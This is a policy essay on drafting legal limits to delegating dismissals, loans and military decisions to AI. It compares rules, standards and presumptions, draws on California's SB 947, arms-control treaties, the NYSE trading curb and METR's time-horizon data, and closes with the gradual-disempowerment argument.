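Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content courts and regulators set afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to study the problem first. They take less work to apply, because under a standard each employer has to predict what a court will want and each court has to work out what the standard requires. The case for a rule therefore grows stronger the more often people need to apply the law.

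Suppose a rule on dismissals costs £5 million to research and draft, and a standard costs £500,000. If employers spend £20 checking each dismissal against the rule and £200 checking it against the standard, the rule becomes cheaper overall after 25,000 dismissals. A large country would reach that number quickly. Banks and insurers refuse people far more often than employers dismiss them, so at similar costs a rule on refusals would become cheaper even sooner.

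Besides frequency, a drafter has to consider how much the systems differ. A warehouse's productivity score has little in common with a chatbot that drafts disciplinary letters, and a rule written for one may not fit the other. Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard where the circumstances rarely repeat. But a drafter can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the rule about the manager instead of the software, because a requirement that the manager speak to the worker is equally clear whatever the system.

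Even a rule like that will fit some cases badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Officials who make an exception whenever the purpose calls for one are treating the rule as a rule of thumb.

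Schauer sees rules largely as a way to allocate power. A police officer who must ticket everybody driving above 55 miles an hour doesn't get to decide what speed is dangerous, but one told to "ensure safe driving" does. Under a standard for AI, the employer judges first whether its own review was good enough, and usually nobody checks. This seems a better reason for a rule than saving on legal fees.

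Kaplow's article treats a law's level of detail as a separate choice from its form, so drafters could reduce the poor fit by adding exceptions, such as one for guide dogs. David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) explains why that process may never end. Most rules can ignore odd cases because those cases are rare. In tax, people seek out any odd case that a rule favors, so it becomes common and lawmakers have to write another rule for it. A standard that lets officials look at what a scheme achieves can then be simpler than the many rules it replaces.

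Employers would look for ways around a limit on delegation. If a rule allowed only a manager who had met a worker to dismiss that worker, a warehouse operator could comply by having one manager greet all 400 recruits on their first day. The rule is harder to get around if the required step takes real work, such as an hour's interview about the complaint.

### California's mixture

California's SB 947 on dismissals, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, combines several forms. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody, and requires them to corroborate decisions that rely "primarily" on one. Once the authorities have shown that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the act. The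 act takes effect in July 2027 and sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The April version required an "independent investigation" whenever the output had assisted in the decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final text, the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. A warehouse manager could therefore check a worker's low rate against the scanner log used to calculate it, even though "corroborate" suggests using separate evidence.

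The act also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. Earlier versions covered "disciplinary, termination, or deactivation" decisions, and the legislature later removed deactivation from most of the bill. But the clause that shifts the burden of proof still begins with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination there. An employer could argue that the burden never shifts when it dismisses someone for non-disciplinary reasons. A court would probably reject this argument because the same sentence later mentions termination, but such mistakes matter more when a law depends on exact wording.

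### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI from deciding who loses a job. It could write any of these clauses:

- **Rule:** "No employer may dismiss a worker without a decision by a manager who has met the worker."
- **Standard:** "No employer may dismiss a worker without meaningful human judgement."
- **Presumption:** "If an employer saw an AI system's output about a worker before dismissing the worker, a court shall presume that the system made the decision and that the dismissal was unlawful. The employer may rebut this with records showing that a manager examined the original evidence, heard the worker's account and had time to do both."

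The rule is weak in one respect, because "decision" could mean anything from a week's investigation to a click. An inspector can establish only that a manager signed and had met the worker, so that is enough under the table. The presumption draws on Colorado's list of evidence, but under Colorado's act an employer who fails to rebut the presumption only has to provide notices and a review.

| Situation | Rule | Standard | Presumption |
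|---|---|---|---|
| A manager dismisses the bottom ten workers on an AI-ranked list | Lawful if the manager has met all ten | Probably unlawful, but open to argument | Unlawful unless records show a review of each worker |
| A director approves 500 AI-recommended dismissals in an hour | Unlawful unless the director has met all 500 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A manager dismisses a worker after reading an AI-written case file | Lawful if they have met | Unclear | Unlawful unless the manager also examined the original evidence and heard the worker |
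| Software suspends a worker in an emergency | Not covered | Not covered, unless a court treats a long suspension as a dismissal | Not covered, with the same possible exception |
| A manager investigates, decides on dismissal, then asks an AI for a second opinion | Lawful if they have met | Lawful | Lawful if the manager kept records |

The rule works worst for the ranked list, because a manager who has met all ten workers can still dismiss them in the order the software put them in. "Met" is also ambiguous, since a manager who has run a remote team by video for three years may never have been in a room with any of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Let ’em Play*, which uses foot faults late in a tennis match as its example, suggests that an official may apply a standard directly, instead of the rule that stands in for it, only when enforcing the rule would do unusual harm and ignoring it once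 would do little harm to predictability. The video-call case would probably meet both conditions, but the drafter could avoid the dispute by defining "met" to include video calls.

All three clauses deal well with the batch of 500. The director had 7.2 seconds for each worker, too little for meaningful judgement. The rule needs the least evidence, because the director almost certainly hasn't met 500 people. However, it would also apply if the company closed a factory and dismissed everyone in it without using software to judge anyone. The presumption would not, because the employer would have seen no AI output about the individual workers.

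The standard is hardest to apply when AI writes the case file. Suppose the manager knows the worker and spends half an hour on a six-page file that omits the worker's two reports of a faulty scanner. One judge might be impressed by the half hour, while another might object that everything the manager knew about the complaint came from the system. Under the presumption, the employer loses if the manager never opened the original records. Reading those records may take three hours, which removes much of the benefit of the file. That much time is reasonable when somebody's job is at stake, but it would be excessive for a smaller decision, such as refusing a change of shift.

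None of the clauses handles the emergency well. Suppose sensors report that a forklift driver has twice swerved into a walkway, and software disables the vehicle and suspends the driver at three in the morning. The rule doesn't cover the suspension because it is not a dismissal, so the employer could leave the driver at home without pay for months. But extending the rule to suspensions would mean waking a manager while the forklift was still moving. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, takes the stricter approach by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the accounts of people who work through apps.

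A separate rule for emergencies would work better. Software could suspend a worker on full pay for up to 48 hours, after which the suspension would end unless a manager had confirmed it. An inspector could check this from two timestamps.

The presumption is weakest when a manager asks AI for a second opinion. A manager who has investigated properly but kept no notes could lose the case just for asking a chatbot whether the dismissal was fair. Managers might stop asking, or ask on their own phones, and some unfair dismissals would go ahead that the AI would have questioned. The legislature could exempt any output the manager first saw after recording a decision and the reasons for it. The exemption should not apply if the manager had planned only a warning but switched to dismissal after seeing the AI's answer.

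Overall, the presumption gives the best results, provided that a court or regulator can demand the employer's records. Presumptions are familiar in employment law. LexisNexis' *EU Platform Work Directive 2024/2831* explains that the directive itself uses one for a different purpose, to presume employment. Choi's *The substantive canons of tax law* argues that courts should treat anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut.

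Weisbach's warning applies to the list of evidence too. If producing the three items guarantees that an employer wins, some employers will open every file for a minute and hold a two-minute call with every worker. The statute should therefore let a court decide how convincing the records are. This makes the result less certain, mainly for employers who do the minimum, since an employer whose manager spent an afternoon on the case is unlikely to lose.

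### How cases and practice fill in a standard

Defenders of standards reply that a word like "meaningful" becomes less vague after the law takes effect. In 2018, an employer could learn very little from the word "solely" in the GDPR. Since the SCHUFA and Uber rulings, a firm knows that a score can itself be a decision and that it needs evidence of its reviewers' qualifications. In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, Schauer (2005) used the term "rulification" for the way standards become rules.

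Lawyers can do the same thing before any court has ruled. Under SB 947, corroborating information "may include" personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), advice to employers from the employment law firm CDF Labor Law, states that a manager "will need to review" all of them. An employer that follows this advice will do more than the act requires.

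Practice can also lower a standard. If every large warehouse spends 20 seconds reviewing each dismissal, an employer will argue that 20 seconds is normal and therefore reasonable. An American court rejected a similar argument in 1932, in a case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm, and working radios would have let their crews hear the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

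The reply is persuasive where courts hear enough cases. Nearly five years passed between the GDPR taking effect and the Uber appeal ruling, and in the meantime firms had mostly non-binding guidance. California may have to wait longer to learn what "primarily" means, because the legislature removed a right to sue for damages that an earlier version of SB 947 gave workers (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can now enforce the act. Kaplow's comparison has to allow for this, because even if employers apply a standard a million times a year, most will still have to guess what it means if only three disputes reach a court.

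A higher court can also stop lower courts from turning a standard into more specific rules. Coenen points out in *Rules Against Rulification* that the US Supreme Court has several times told lower courts to apply its standards directly, without developing subsidiary rules. A legislature that wants "meaningful human judgement" to become more exact should therefore say so and have a regulator publish examples.

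### Rival states without a shared court

The presumption works only if somebody can demand records and rule on them, and usually nobody has that authority over rival states. If China suspected that American software had chosen a target by itself, it could not order the Pentagon to hand over its logs. The Pentagon would have good military reasons to withhold them, so a refusal would not prove that the software had chosen the target by itself.

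Standards also appeal to diplomats because states can interpret them differently. The United States and China could both accept "human control" over military AI because each can believe that its present practice already complies. The Geneva draft's "context-appropriate" judgement gives each army similar freedom. But this vagueness makes a breach almost impossible to identify, because an accused government will answer that it exercised control as it understands the word, and no court will set a common meaning.

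One weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is that it bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a fermenter is legal depends on what its owner wants it for. The convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The treaty on missile defence that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the same year worked better in one respect. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government maintained that it was for tracking objects in space, but any country with a satellite could see where it stood and which way it faced. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the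 radar broke the treaty, and the government agreed to take it down without any court being involved. The treaty's clear wording had made the accusation credible to other countries and the denial embarrassing.

Few forms of delegation are as visible as the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Foreign governments can't see whether an officer considered an AI's list of targets or how a president receives a warning. They could more easily check compliance with a ban on weapons that target people, by examining the software of captured drones, or with a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines. In both cases, evidence of a breach would involve a physical object.

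Such bans are harder to agree on because each government can see what it would lose. Russia has spent years developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and would have to give it up under the second ban. The bans would also still allow most military delegation, including the ranking of targets. Even so, two or three such bans would probably restrain rivals more than a promise of human control over everything, because a government that broke a ban would risk being caught.

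Two states can also clarify vague terms without a court if they both want the agreement to last. The 1972 missile treaty restricted tests "in an ABM mode", meaning tests of equipment as part of a missile defence, and the two sides disagreed about what that covered. A joint commission they had set up to discuss such questions in private agreed on a more exact meaning in 1978. American and Chinese officials could do the same for their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, starting with whether a launch order that a leader gives years in advance counts as human control.

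## Whether a limit keeps its meaning as AI systems change

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American shares, fell 22.6%. The New York Stock Exchange responded by restricting index arbitrage, in which traders use computers to buy either the shares in an index or futures contracts on it, whichever is cheaper, and sell the other. From 1988, traders could not send these orders through the exchange's automated system once the Dow had moved 50 points in a day. From 1990 they could, but only at prices that would not push the market further in the same direction.

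The 50-point limit lost its meaning as the Dow rose, even though anyone could check whether the index had moved that far. When the exchange proposed the limit, 50 points was about 2.5% of the Dow. By early 1998 it was less than 0.7%, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. The exchange's proposal had allowed it to adjust the figure to stay near 2.5%, but it never did. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007) records that the curb, which was meant for unusually volatile days, took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, or more than once per trading day on average.

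In February 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved a 2% trigger for the curb, to be converted into points every quarter. The SEC (1999) calculated that this trigger would have activated the curb 42 times in 1998. The curb took effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

The exchange abolished the curb in October 2007, having concluded that it neither restrained nor increased volatility. The curb had been triggered 15 times that year by the exchange's own count, or 17 according to a Reuters report cited in Finextra's *NYSE drops curbs on program trading*. It also covered only index arbitrage, and traders had invented many other strategies since 1988. By then, index arbitrage made up about 4.6% of the shares traded on the exchange, according to a news report reproduced in iTulip's *NYSE Eliminates Trading Curbs Dating Back to 1987*.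 The 1999 reform had corrected the number, but the rule still applied only to a shrinking part of the market.

### Four kinds of change

A limit on delegating decisions to AI could age in four ways:

- A fixed number loses its scale, as the 50 points did.
- The AI takes on longer tasks, so one approval covers far more work.
- AI writes more of the evidence, so the person approving a decision knows less independently.
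- Rivals automate, so obeying the limit costs more than it used to.

The 50-point curb became stricter over time. Longer tasks and AI-written evidence would instead weaken a limit on delegation, because people would still approve decisions as the law requires but control less of what they approve. This weakening is harder to notice because the firms under the limit have no reason to complain.

### One approval for a minute's work or a day's

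METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), or grew about threefold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

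Suppose a bank must have an officer approve whatever its AI agent does. At first the agent drafts an email asking a loan applicant for a missing bank statement, which would take a person a minute, and the officer spends a minute reading it before approving. Later the agent does a day's work, processing 24 loan applications that would take an officer 20 minutes each, and asks for approval of the whole batch at the end. If the officer still spends a minute on each approval, one minute of review now covers 480 minutes of work. For an officer who gives 360 approvals a day, the approval log would look the same under both arrangements, but those approvals would cover six hours of work under the old one and 360 working days under the new one.

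Mistakes accumulate too. If the agent makes one choice for each minute of human work and gets one choice in 1,000 wrong, the email has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake. The day's batch has about a 38% chance of containing at least one, assuming the agent doesn't catch its own errors.

Time horizons probably exaggerate how much work firms can hand over today. A bank would not give an agent a job that the agent had only an even chance of finishing, and METR's tests are tidier than most office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the projections for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none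 of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

OpenAI's own figures are still rising quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Naam's objection gives good reason to doubt that a single approval already covers a day's reliable work in most offices, but a law written now would have to last for years.

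Some human approvals already cover several decisions made by AI. The Rundown AI describes Anthropic's account of Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the repair. By then, Claude had already decided what was wrong and how to fix it. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking their work would have about ten minutes for each hour the agents ran.

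### When AI writes the evidence

The plumber's loan officer can check the AI's summary against two years of bank statements. But suppose the plumber's own AI assistant writes the application, the accountant's software writes the letter confirming the plumber's income, and the bank's system summarises the phone call about the van. The officer could then read every page without reading anything written by a person.

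This matters because a second source, like a second reviewer, helps only if its mistakes are different. Say the AI's summary gets income badly wrong in 5% of files like the plumber's, and the officer checks it against the accountant's letter. If the accountant worked out the income separately and is also wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong in about one file in 400. If the same model produced both documents from the same statements, both could give the same wrong figure in one file in 20.

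Colorado's presumption could weaken in this way without a change in wording, because an AI-written reference and an AI summary of the interview would arguably count as "substantial information" other than the tool's output. To prevent this, a drafter could require at least one source that no AI has written or edited, such as the bank's transaction records or a conversation with the applicant. That would work only while officers can still interpret such sources, and they may lose that skill if they rarely use it.

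### Obeying a limit that rivals ignore

A rule might require a bank's officers to spend 20 minutes on each of its 2,000 daily loan applications, at a cost of £10 per application. The rule puts no lender at a disadvantage while they all work this way. If an online lender outside the rule then starts deciding applications for 10p each, the bank pays nearly £20,000 a day more than its rival for the same number of decisions, or about £5 million over 250 working days. The officers' work hasn't changed, but the bank now stands to save about £5 million a year if it can get the rule weakened or move its lending elsewhere.

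The New York curb had a similar gap because it applied only to that exchange, so brokers could take restricted trades to its rivals. Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, found that the curb still sharply reduced index arbitrage, by as much as two-thirds according to the President's Working Group. The share and futures markets stayed linked, but price differences between them took longer to disappear. A limit that doesn't bind rivals can therefore have some effect, but it is unlikely to survive a cost gap that keeps growing.

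### Keeping the number current

Indexing worked for the New York curb because the exchange could look up the Dow. Limits on AI have no equally reliable index. A legislature could require one minute of review for every hour of human work that an approval covers, so that a batch representing eight hours' work would need eight minutes. Somebody would have to estimate how long a person would have taken, and the bank would estimate low. Even METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it updated its tests in January 2026, and had estimated the rest. An index based on time horizons would also need frequent updates. At their current rate of growth, a figure set in January would be off by a factor of ten by the following January.

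A scheduled review can deal with changes that no index captures, but only if it takes place. In 1988 the President's Working Group also recommended halting all share trading if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12%, and expected quarterly reviews of that figure. The exchanges adopted the halt but did not raise the figure until early 1997, by which time a fall of less than 5% was enough to trigger it. The new figure of 350 points was still too low. It first halted trading in October 1997, when the Dow had fallen 4.5%, and the Working Group's staff later found the halt unnecessary. The exchanges then switched to triggers based on percentage falls.

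A limit with an expiry date lapses unless somebody acts to renew it. The SEC first approved the index arbitrage curb as a six-month pilot, then approved the 1990 version for one year. Before that year ended, the exchange had to report on how the curb was working. The curb became permanent in October 1991, and its 50-point figure then went unchanged for more than seven years. But the exchange that wrote the report wanted to keep the rule, and it found that the curb dampened volatility. A firm that dislikes a limit on AI could also wait for it to expire, and a deadlocked legislature might be enough to let that happen. The drafter could reverse that incentive by having a stricter limit take effect on the expiry date unless the legislature renews or replaces the old one.

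### Pressure on whoever can change the limit

All of these remedies give somebody the power to revise the limit, and those with the most to gain will lobby that person hardest. When the New York exchange proposed to loosen its curb in 1998, the SEC received three letters. A futures exchange and a group of four large brokerages, including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, supported the change and wanted the curb eventually abolished. One investment firm, Neuberger Berman, objected that greater volatility would hurt small investors. The brokerages had a good case, and the SEC shared their doubts about singling out one kind of trading. But no small investor wrote in, and rejected loan applicants probably wouldn't follow a consultation on review times either. The law could require a regulator to publish its reasons and to hear from a body that represents those applicants, though neither step would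 make the regulator independent of the industry.

### Limits tied to consequences or evidence

A drafter can avoid some revisions by limiting what each approval may do instead of how many approvals there are. If each approval could release at most £50,000, the officer would have to approve a batch of 24 loans of £8,000 in at least four parts, however capable the agent was. Refusals release no money, so the rule would also need to limit how many people each approval affects, say to ten.

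Amounts of money still go out of date. The New York exchange defined a programme trade as a coordinated purchase or sale of at least 15 stocks, with a threshold of $1 million that was the same in 2007 as in 1998. Counting people works for longer, but it can miss delayed effects. An agent that raises the bank's cutoff score from 580 to 600 refuses nobody that day but may refuse thousands of people over the next year. The limit would have to count everyone the change was likely to affect, and the bank would have to forecast that number honestly.

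Another approach is to loosen a limit only when a firm proves that doing so is safe, as the American train-crew rule does for large railroads that want one-person crews. A regulator might allow a bank shorter reviews if the bank's officers caught nearly all the errors the regulator had planted. The permission should apply only to the version of the AI that was tested, since a test in March is weak evidence about a model the bank installs in June.

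However, evidence often doesn't settle whether to keep a limit, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. The President's Working Group reviewed four statistical studies of the New York curb. The two with the most data found weak to moderate effects on volatility, and the two earlier ones had small samples. The exchange would probably have had to drop the curb by 1998 if keeping it had required strong evidence, but the brokerages might also have struggled to find strong evidence that dropping it was safe. For decisions that could do irreversible harm, the burden of proof should fall on the firm that wants to delegate more. Even then, a test based on accuracy would gradually allow firms to delegate every decision that AI makes better than people.

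The best combination is probably a cap on consequences, with money amounts indexed to inflation, and a requirement to apply separately for each loosening of the limit. This would work fairly well as AI systems take on longer tasks. It would be less effective against the problem of AI-written evidence, and it could even make it harder for firms under the rule to compete with firms outside it.

### Keeping every decision and losing influence anyway

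A more serious objection is that a limit could stay fully in force and still fail. People might make every decision the law reserves for them while AI supplied the options, the information and the incentives. Under the gradual disempowerment argument, this is how they would lose control.

OpenAI provides an early example. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still choose what the company researches, which findings it follows up, and whether to expand, halt or release a system. These would be good decisions for an AI company to reserve for people. But OpenAI's agents now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so people increasingly choose among results that agents produced. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's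 coding agent helped generate key insights for that model's successor. Refusing the agents' help would also be hard. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

The reply is that a person who can still refuse has some influence over what others propose. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in 1978 for American school budgets, where officials propose an amount and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters want to spend $10 million and refusal would leave spending at $9 million, they will accept up to about $11 million, which is no further from what they want than $9 million is. If refusal would cut spending to $4 million, they will accept up to $16 million. The same right to refuse protects them much less when refusing would hurt them more.

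A director who can refuse an AI's plan is in a similar position. Even if the AI has no preferences of its own, its supplier or the department that configured it may well prefer one outcome. The director can reject a bad plan and lose little if the bank has enough practised officers to carry on without the system, but will accept almost any plan if it has only a handful. So the reply is correct about the value of refusal, but that value depends on keeping a tolerable alternative, and reserving a decision for the director does not by itself preserve one.

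Refusing well also takes knowledge, though less than designing the options. A director who can't judge a plan can still turn down anything irreversible, or ask for a second plan from a different supplier. This gives people a check on sudden and obvious changes. It works less well against gradual ones, because a plan that would be unacceptable as a whole can be split into 20 steps, each easy to reverse and none of which the director has a particular reason to refuse.
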